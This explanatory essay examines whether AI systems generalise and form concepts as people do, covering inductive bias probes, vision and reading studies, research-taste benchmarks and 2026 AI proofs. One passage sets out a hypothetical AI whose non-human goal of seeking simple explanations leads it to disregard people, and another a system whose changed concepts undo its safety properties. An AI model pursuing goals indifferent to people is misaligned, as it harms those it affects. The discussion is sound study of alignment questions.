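Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits has also learned Newtonian mechanics. The method, called an inductive bias probe, gives the trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examines how the network extends it to other cases. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should readily learn to predict the force on a planet, because under Newton's law the force depends only on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them. The network predicted orbits well, but it did not generalise to forces as Newton's laws require.

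This doesn't contradict the theorems about world models, which apply to agents that can handle many goals or many changes to their environment. Predicting orbits is one task, and a network can do it by continuing the shape of a path without calculating any forces. The probe gave a similar result for networks trained on the board game Othello. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, and quite different arrangements of pieces can allow the same moves. A network has little need to distinguish between such positions to predict the next legal move. The distinctions matter for other tasks, and networks that did better on the probes also did better when retrained on new tasks that depended on the underlying rules.

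More varied evidence can bring networks closer together. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many networks on standard problems in physics, changing only the random starting point from one network to the next. They built the networks so that they could express theories in either of two traditional forms, Lagrangian or Hamiltonian. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness s, at position x and with velocity v, the two forms begin from different quantities:

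Lagrangian: ½mv² − ½sx²

Hamiltonian: ½mv² + ½sx²

The Hamiltonian form uses momentum, mv, in place of velocity. Each form has its own equations of motion, but both give the same acceleration, −sx/m, so no measurement of the spring could distinguish between them. As Fu and colleagues trained the networks on more physical systems, the networks' theories tended to converge, though they sometimes settled into separate groups. A network's random starting point also strongly affected what it learned.

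*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks may differ from an ideal learner in a more basic way, which it calls the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. Conventional training, on this view, tends to split what should be a single piece of knowledge into disconnected pieces and to mix up things that should be independent. For example, a network that draws faces might store the left and right eyes separately instead of learning that faces are symmetrical. It could still draw perfect faces, but an adjustment meant to widen both eyes might widen only one, or change the mouth as well.

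The hypothesis came from research on evolving neural networks and artificial life, and it remains a conjecture about large models. If it is correct, good performance is a poor guide to whether a network has learned a general idea. The Go programs that learned to defend against some rings but not others behaved roughly this way, although their failures may have had other causes. A fractured network could also do well on the neighbour tests, because they compare which inputs a network treats as similar, not how many separate pieces of knowledge it uses to do so.

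## Do more capable models generalise more like people?

As models become more capable, their answers often become more like people's, but in several tests the resemblance levels off or shrinks once the models match or outperform people. The resemblance is also hard to attribute to competition, because language models learn from text that people wrote. They could pick up human assumptions by copying them, even if different assumptions would have worked equally well.

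### Inherited or necessary?

If people expect wolves to share more hidden properties with dogs than with frogs, their writing will reflect this, and a model that learns to predict their sentences will acquire the same expectation. But a model might also need this expectation to make good predictions about real animals, no matter who described them. Both explanations imply that better language models will appear to generalise more like people, at least at first.

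The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that an AI's training data matter more than its hardware or learning algorithm. For instance, reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights. The essay also argues that few kinds of mind work well, so competent minds tend to be alike. As evidence, it says that the most competent AI systems have much the same architecture and that accurate image networks form similar features, such as curve detectors. It predicts that octopuses who had invented the same technology would have reasonably human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a large scale.

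These arguments can conflict. If octopuses trained an AI, the first argument implies that it would resemble them wherever they differ from people, while the second implies that it could not differ much from either. The shared architecture is weak evidence for the second argument, since engineers copy one another's designs. The essay also concedes that large models trained only to predict text are "pretty alien".

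The best test would compare two equally capable systems, only one of which had learned from people. If competition forces human assumptions on every learner, both should have them. Go programs that learn by self-play come close to being the system that hasn't learned from people, and they became superhuman even though they generalised about rings of stones more narrowly than amateurs do. Language models can't provide this test because language is itself human data.

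A weaker test keeps the kind of data fixed and increases ability. If high ability requires human assumptions, the most able systems should generalise at least as much like people as the competent ones do. Image networks suit this test fairly well because, although people choose and label the photographs, the photographs also record how light falls on objects, which no person decided.

### Vision

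In 2013, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures similarly to neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys and people. Many researchers hoped that as networks improved, they would automatically become better models of the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports three tests in which this stopped happening.

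The first uses Brain-Score, a public leaderboard. Researchers record from monkeys' neurons while the animals look at pictures, give the same pictures to a network, and fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activity. They then test the formula on other recordings. Among the best-scoring networks, similarity to the neurons rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70 per cent. At that point the networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Similarity fell among more accurate networks.

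The second test builds on *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), an earlier study from the same group. It used recordings of neurons in monkeys that looked at different places in natural photographs. Of several hundred networks, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a network from 2019.

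For the third test, people played an online game in which they taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the important parts of each picture. Linsley and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The network closest to people captured about half the variation in what people highlighted, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which people mostly ignored.

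Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, got a different result for behaviour. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, so they could vary the size of the network and the amount of data separately. To compare behaviour, they checked whether networks confused the same objects as primates did across 240 pictures. They summarised the results with two curves:

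behavioural similarity = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural similarity = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. A score of 1 is the highest possible given the measurement noise.

| Operations in training | Behavioural similarity | Neural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |
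| 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |

On these curves, behaviour eventually becomes fully primate-like, but very slowly, while neural similarity levels off just below one half. Halving the remaining behavioural disagreement takes about 100,000 times as much computation, since 2 to the power 1/0.06 is roughly 100,000. The prediction that behaviour becomes fully primate-like assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the networks it was fitted to.

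Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same levelling off in eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain scan. Widely used networks that other groups had trained followed the same curves. This may not contradict the fall that Linsley and colleagues report, because a formula like the ones above can only rise or flatten, so it would not reveal a gentle decline. Neither group finds that neural similarity keeps growing.

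The value at which similarity levels off depends partly on the measurement. Gokce and colleagues also found that scores rise steadily as researchers use more brain data to fit the formula, and that the amount of data affects scores more than anything else they varied. A score of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that networks share 48 per cent of human vision.

The two results about behaviour can both be right, because models' answers can become more like people's even as their methods become less so. Gokce and Schrimpf compared which objects get confused with which, while the study using the highlighting game compared where in the picture the evidence comes from. A network that relies on backgrounds could confuse a wolf with a husky as often as a person does, but for a different reason.

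### Where the visual resemblance comes from

Some of the resemblance exists before any training. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks with random weights already matched neurons fairly well. Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, started with a weaker match but caught up when trained on enough data. In this case, engineers' design choices and a large set of photographs could partly replace each other.

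Similarity also depends on the choice of training images. Training on handwritten digits hardly improved it, and training on pictures of places helped less than training on varied objects. Choosing categories to reflect what matters to people made little difference, at least on this measure. EcoSet, whose categories researchers chose this way, led to a predicted ceiling of 0.48, compared with 0.46 for ImageNet.

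More direct kinds of human data have a larger effect. Linsley and colleagues trained networks both to recognise objects and to base their decisions on the image areas that people had highlighted. The networks' responses became more like those of monkeys' neurons, and their errors on adversarial images became more human. Gokce and colleagues trained networks partly on brain recordings. The networks' similarity to the recordings rose for all but one of the training datasets, with no clear sign of levelling off, and the gains carried over to recordings from other datasets. So standard kinds of network can represent images in a more human way, but ordinary training for accuracy does not make them do so.

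*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, 2025) used people's judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. The researchers trained a model to imitate these judgements, used it to label a much larger set of pictures, and retrained several vision networks on the result. The networks came to organise objects more as people do, for instance by grouping animals together even when they look different. They also did better at some ordinary tasks, such as learning a new category from a few examples. The networks had to get these concepts from people, but their improvement is some of the best evidence that human concepts are useful in themselves, so developers who cared only about performance would have a reason to adopt them.

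### Reading

Language models give a probability for each next word, so researchers can compare them with readers. A word's surprisal is the model's log loss on that word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal, so a model whose probabilities match people's expectations should predict their reading times well.

Among small language models, those that predict text better also predict people's reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that among larger models, those that predicted the next word more accurately were worse at predicting how long people took to read it. The larger models were especially likely to underestimate the time people spend on names. Oh and colleagues later traced much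 of this mismatch to rare words, which large models learn to predict far better than people can.

Large models and people could differ in this way even if they had the same inductive assumptions. Suppose a person and a model start with the same prior and both use Laplace's rule to judge whether a certain first name will come before a certain surname. The person has seen the surname three times, always after that first name, and gives the pairing a probability of 4/5. The model has seen it 3,000 times, also always after that first name, and gives a probability of 3,001/3,002. The surprisal is 0.32 bits for the person and less than 0.001 bits for the model. People also forget, and they have read far less than a model trained on trillions of words. Reading times show that capable models can differ from people in what they expect, but not how much of the difference would remain if both had the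 same experience.

### Induction and simplicity

Psychologists study inductive assumptions more directly by asking people how far a property extends, such as whether ostriches have a certain enzyme if robins do. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked people and two OpenAI models questions of this kind. GPT-3.5 missed many of the human patterns, and the more capable GPT-4 reproduced most of them.

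The main exception was a case where more evidence makes people less confident. People who learn that crows and peacocks have a property readily conclude that all birds have it. If they also learn that rabbits have it, they often become less sure that all birds do, presumably because they stop thinking of it as a property of birds. GPT-4 didn't show this effect. It's debatable whether it should have. A property that crows, peacocks and rabbits share may well belong to all birds and many other animals, so a better reasoner could answer such a question less like a person would.

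Another method recovers a learner's prior by repeatedly feeding its own guesses back to it. Suppose one bag of red and white balls is three quarters red and another is one quarter red, and the learner initially gives the mostly red bag a probability of 0.8 of being the source. The experimenter draws a ball from one of the bags, and the learner guesses which bag it came from, choosing each bag with its posterior probability. The experimenter then draws the next ball from the bag the learner guessed, and the process repeats. If the first ball comes from the mostly white bag, the chance that the learner guesses "mostly red" is 0.66 in the first round, 0.78 in the second and 0.80 in the third, where it stays. By then the guesses reflect only the prior, whichever bag the first ball came from.

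Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this procedure to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. GPT-4's priors about causes, proportions and everyday quantities broadly resembled those that earlier experiments had found in people. For everyday quantities such as how long people live, a good prior reflects the facts, which are in the training text. The resemblance there could therefore come from people's assumptions, from the facts, or from both.

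In *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models find the simplest explanation. They gave models an incomplete description of an invented world and some observations to explain. For example, if every member of a species is blue, one general rule explains this more simply than a separate statement about each animal. The models handled simple worlds, but their explanations got worse as the worlds became more complicated. A model can miss the simplest explanation without being biased towards complex ones, and people also miss simple explanations when they have a lot to keep track of.

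Newer models are much better at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules the player must discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the benchmark's makers had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models eventually solved. But GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, matched and then surpassed human efficiency on the levels it completed. To learn a game that quickly, a player must try plausible rules early, so Astra's assumptions evidently suit these games about as well as a person's do. However, people designed the games and made sure that people could solve them, so different assumptions might work in a world that no human had designed.

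### Judging research

Researchers seldom get quick feedback on which projects to pursue, so experience corrects their assumptions slowly and there is little basis for selection. The task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) was to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for.

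Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, with whom the researcher had not discussed the scores.

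| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, so researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when they felt strongly and had discussed the proposals.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. Random guesses on 92 independent pairs would typically vary by about five points either side of 50 per cent, so 60 per cent is only narrowly above chance. The same proposals also appear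 in several pairs, which makes the result less certain. The other leading models scored within the range expected from guessing.

Part of the gap arose because, when two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, even though their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. The post accompanying *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 matched the experts on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Choosing at random would have matched them on about half, so Fable 5 seems to have applied a consistent standard that the experts did not share. Hiding the question raised models' scores on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Training that rewards models for answering what users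 ask could easily produce this habit. If so, selection by developers has made the models less like experts, at least in this respect.

### Are experts the right standard?

Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23 per cent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or combined these differently. Experts in the same small field evidently start with different priors, so a model has no single human prior to share here.

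Readers of the post also questioned the comparison. Unlike the models, the researchers could discuss the proposals, and in reply to one reader, one author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader estimated that each proposal got only about ten minutes of a researcher's time, and thought that the models also had too little opportunity to think and look things up.

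A deeper problem is that experts can be wrong. The labels in TASTE record which proposals experts liked, without testing which would have worked. In subjects where answers can be checked, a model that disagrees with people is sometimes right. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, discusses TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of them right, but the benchmark's makers had at first marked several of its correct answers wrong, because the human solutions contained errors that the model had avoided. A test that scored only agreement with those solutions would have penalised the model for being more accurate.

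Researchers have tried other standards for judging ideas. In 2025, *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would attract citations. The models did badly, but the test's makers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's value. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models' more than 90,000 proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the researchers' work but rarely the same concrete approaches. Inheritance from text would produce roughly this result, since the earlier literature already contained each field's problems and methods but not the following year's approaches.

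*IdeaTaste* tested whether the models' unusual proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked. Experts reviewed the models' proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. They rated the proposals lower than the papers, especially on expected chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the models made worse choices, though experts might also undervalue unfamiliar approaches.

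Models do better when the question has already been chosen. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Everyday work shows a similar weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wants.

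*TasteVal* (2026) scores a model's research choices by how the experiments turn out, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and the best model did better than human experts. Experiments can settle only some questions, and many proposals in TASTE concern risks from future systems that nobody can yet run. But where both tests apply, a model that correctly backs an idea most experts would reject loses marks on TASTE and gains them on TasteVal.

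## How alien could AI reasoning become?

An AI system could have goals that no person shares and still make the same predictions as people. It could also reach familiar conclusions using concepts that no person has. In chess and mathematics, where AI systems have surpassed people in some respects, experts have been able to learn some of the systems' ideas, though often slowly. Lasting differences in judgement are more likely on questions whose answers take a long time to learn or are never learned.

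### A taste for simplicity without human goals

Schmidhuber, who proposed the speed prior, has argued that an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations would be fascinated by people and protect them. Simple explanations are more often correct, and people tend to find simplicity beautiful. A symmetrical face, for example, takes less information to describe because one side mirrors the other. He concluded that such an AI would value people for their science and art.

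Yudkowsky and his fellow AI safety researcher Nate Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective* that people are an inefficient source of simple explanations. The AI could build devices that expand a short number, called a seed, into a long string of digits that looks random, and then reveal the seed. A hundred-digit seed and a short program might account for a billion digits. These devices would provide complicated observations followed by simple explanations far more often than conversations with scientists could.

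The AI in this example prefers simple explanations, as people do, and might predict the world exactly as a human scientist would. Only its goals differ. The example shows that learners can share inductive assumptions without sharing goals, but it gives no reason to expect their assumptions to differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae. None evolved to eat less, although someone might expect that. Selection favoured slow growth without determining how the beetles achieved it. Similarly, training that rewards correct answers doesn't determine how a network finds them, as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms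 for addition show.

### Are all capable learners alike?

Some alignment researchers expect much less variety, arguing that all capable general learners use simple learning procedures, which generalise well for the same reason that simple hypotheses do. In machine learning, simple designs with more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones, and these researchers expect that evolution found a simple procedure for the brain too. On this view, AI systems should generalise much as people do, and may even acquire values in a similar way.

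These researchers point out that the language model GPT-3 was as bad at multiplying large numbers as people are without pen and paper, although evolution had no part in its design. They also note that adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks with other designs, and that networks trained on similar data form similar representations.

The multiplication example may only reflect a shared limit, since neither GPT-3 nor a person without paper could write down intermediate steps. Adversarial examples are better evidence that networks resemble one another than that they resemble people. A person would still see a panda in the picture that one network labelled a gibbon.

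Mathematical proofs show a similar pattern. In Euclid's *Elements*, most proofs rely on earlier propositions. For example, Euclid proves that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles by drawing a line parallel to one side and using earlier results about parallels. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the results cited in AI and human proofs of Euclid's propositions. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and this held across models. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

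The models have presumably learned from human proofs, including Euclid's, but they still prove things differently from humans. Their similarity to one another may simply come from similar designs and training data.

### Concepts that people lack

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three reasons advanced AI might use concepts that people don't have. There are many ways to divide up the world, and the human way depends partly on human needs and brains. Unfamiliar concepts might also work better for some tasks, such as answering hard scientific questions. Finally, reality may be very different from how people picture it, so a system that models it more accurately would move away from that picture.

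The need to save computation could favour either familiar or unfamiliar concepts. Calculating a cannonball's path takes far more work with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, which favours the familiar concepts. But an advanced mathematical concept can save work by allowing a system to recognise a new problem as a case of one already solved.

Del Rivo expects different results for different kinds of concept.

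| Kind of concept | Examples | Del Rivo's expectation for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Dogs, tables, roundness | Alien versions are unlikely once a system reliably picks out the same things as people |
| Theoretical and mathematical | The basic entities of physics | Alien concepts are very likely |
| Specialised | A pawn in chess | New concepts are likely in areas that people have not yet conceptualised |

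Human history offers some support for the top two rows. Physicists have replaced the basic concepts of ancient Greek physics, but the concept of a dog has hardly changed.

The evidence from vision is less clear, since some accurate image networks rely partly on backgrounds. But a background can help a network label a photograph of a dog without helping it recognise dogs in other settings, so these networks may not yet recognise dogs reliably enough to test Del Rivo's prediction.

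Concepts also matter for goals, because an agent's goals refer to things in its model of the world. A machine that maximises paperclips needs some concept of a paperclip. Del Rivo worries about a system that has useful safety properties but stops believing that there are such things as human beings. It might behave very differently, even though nobody had changed its goals.

A concept can be unfamiliar and still be learnable. Del Rivo imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500. The explanation would be very hard to follow at first, but students today learn the same ideas in a few years.

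### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its concepts of good play did not come from people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new concepts from the program and find chess positions that illustrate them. After being shown these positions, four top grandmasters all became better at solving similar ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

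The AlphaZero experiment is good evidence that a system can develop ideas without human examples and that people can still learn some of them. But it covers only concepts that the method could extract and illustrate, so AlphaZero may have others that are harder to teach. A player can also learn to find the right move without being able to explain why it is right. AI systems can also miss ideas that people find easy. Go programs that learned by self-play failed to learn one about rings of stones that amateurs readily understand.

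### Making sense of AI proofs

In 2026, AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians have been trying to put the proofs into familiar terms. Some of the results were surprising mainly because the systems had searched where people hadn't. Most mathematicians who worked on one old conjecture by Paul Erdős believed, as he did, that it was true, so they tried to prove it. An AI system looked for a counterexample instead and found one by using and extending known techniques. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, says that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that people might dismiss. This kind of success requires persistence and testing unpopular hypotheses, but not necessarily new concepts.

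People sometimes miss a good method out of habit. On another of Erdős's problems, number 1196, people found it natural to switch from analysis to probability. The AI proof kept to analysis by using the von Mangoldt function, which equals ln p for any positive power of a prime p and zero for every other whole number. If you add up the function's values for all the divisors of a number, you get that number's logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute ln 2, ln 3 and ln 2, and the rest contribute zero, so the total is ln(2 × 3 × 2) = ln 12. Mathematicians already knew this function, but its use here was unexpected.

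The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026. Experts found that the proof connected existing ideas in unexpected ways, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

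OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on the same day, looked much stranger. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, as a clock does at 12. Even when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

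Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In her first reactions, published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness". The proof was hard to understand partly because the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. About three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues and with GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz announced a two-hour talk that would give her "mental map" of it. She now described the main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test".

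A code here is a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that someone can test it by reading only a few symbols. For every subset of the message's binary digits, the Hadamard code records whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s. A three-digit message has eight subsets, so its Hadamard code has eight symbols. The "long code", a standard tool in this field, records the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message, which takes 256 symbols. Moshkovitz describes the new construction by relating it to something specialists already know. In her first reaction, she also thought that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

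Specialists also simplified other results. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for solving it in about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a million numbers, that is only about 1 per cent fewer steps, all else being equal, but it refutes a conjecture that had stood for decades. Anthropic let Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams write up the result, and Vassilevska Williams says in a note on the write-up that they simplified and strengthened the model's proof.

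Later in October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has been harder to understand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Computer checks confirmed the proof, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

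The proof's length makes it seem stranger than it is. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted making it long partly for fun and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted two shorter versions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives their lengths and describes checks of the compact one.

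| Version of the proof | Approximate length in lines |
|---|---|
| Original | 17,000,000 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 |

Even for a single proof, the shortest version is not the easiest to understand. The compact edition is less than 1/200 as long as the original, but the edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one.

Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI systems. Its 22 November draft still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre in early December to hear about the proof.

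In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge traces the proof to an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem in a different mathematical setting. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

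These cases suggest that people can understand a result reached by an unfamiliar route. But they are not a representative sample, because OpenAI released 377 results on a single day and specialists have concentrated on the most important proofs. Many of the people explaining the proofs also rely on AI help.

The systems had also learned human mathematics. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that their success depends on theories mathematicians have refined over centuries. A system that developed mathematics without human training data might produce proofs that are much harder to translate.

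### Is proof a special case?

In mathematics, people can accept a conclusion without understanding how anyone found it. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a machine can check a formal proof whether or not people can understand it. Ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but people can understand and share the ideas in them.

One independent program checked 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the original Riemann proof depends on. A person who read one a minute for 40 hours a week would need about twelve years to finish, and might still not understand why the theorem is true.

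Automatic proof checking allows AI systems to use methods that make no sense to people, because a search can keep any proof that passes. But it also limits how far their conclusions can differ from people's, since anyone who accepts the axioms and rules of inference has to accept a theorem with a valid proof.

Few other subjects have a test as strict as a proof, but a good record can also give people reason to trust a system. Doctors might trust one that has diagnosed thousands of patients correctly, even if they don't understand how it does so. The record is weaker evidence than a proof, because the next patient may differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If so, the way AI reasons in testable fields may become very foreign to people,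 though they could still verify its conclusions.

Testing alone gives developers little reason to make their systems' methods understandable, so people who want explanations may have to reward them separately. Sanderson (2026) says in *If math is more than proof* that solving problems used to be a proxy for improving human understanding. Sanderson proposes that academics get credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they would for a new proof. Tao expects the final stage, when a result gets its "right proof" and enters the textbooks, to be the slowest and the hardest for AI tools to speed up.

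### Translating a network's activity

Researchers can also look for a system's ideas in its internal activity. Anthropic trains Claude to translate this activity into readable text using natural language autoencoders, which compress the activity into text and then reconstruct the activity from that text. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the information in the original activity.

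Even then, a reader may not interpret the words in the way the reconstruction depends on. A concept with no word in any human language would also need a longer description. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is proving tractable. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

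A rough translation could show which concepts a network is using without explaining how it computes the answer. That would help people detect an unfamiliar concept, but learning to use it might take as much work as Moshkovitz put into the Unique Games proof.

### What can we predict?

The four things that two learners can share differ in how predictable they are.

| What an AI system might share with people | How well we can predict it | What could make the system differ |
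|---|---|---|
| The expectation that patterns continue | Very well, if patterns continued in its training tasks | Training where events make their own repetition less likely |
| A preference for simplicity | Fairly well, but not how strong it will be | Tasks with complex rules, or unusual network components |
| The same measure of simplicity | Only roughly | Different hardware, design or computing time |
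| The same concepts and methods | Better for broad categories than for details, and poorly for advanced theories | Different data or senses, or abilities beyond the human level |

The invariance theorem limits the total gap in predictive success between systems with different measures of simplicity, but not how much their concepts differ. Minsky's argument about limited minds makes some overlap in concepts likely, but he did not expect this overlap to extend to complicated ideas.

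Similarity to human reasoning is easier to predict for today's language models than for learners in general, because these models are trained on human data. A model trained on human mathematics will probably begin with human definitions, but we can be less confident about what it will add once it can test its own ideas.

### When answers come late or never

Competition corrects a learner's assumptions only as fast as results arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives a research programme a 0.9 probability of success and another gives it 0.1. Each result is twice as likely if the programme will succeed as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, each result then doubles the odds of success that each forecaster assigns.

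| Results seen | Optimist's probability | Sceptic's probability | Time at one result a day | Time at one result a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | None | None |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 3 days | 30 years |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 7 days | 70 years |

The forecasters nearly agree after a week if they get results daily, but their starting assumptions matter for a whole career if they get one result every ten years. More intelligence can help them learn more from each result or design a faster experiment, but both can reason perfectly and still disagree if the results don't distinguish between their hypotheses.

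For many important questions, there is little feedback on whether an answer is right. Nobody can yet observe how a policy will affect people in fifty years, or test a safety method on an AI system that does not exist. Developers and customers then have to judge an answer by its argument, its style or its agreement with what they already think.

The lack of feedback makes large differences possible but not inevitable. A language model may start with opinions close to human ones. Later training on mathematics or programming could change how it weighs evidence on other questions, and there would be no results to check whether the change was an improvement. People also disagree with each other, as *TASTE* showed, so there isn't always a single human judgement to compare with the model's.

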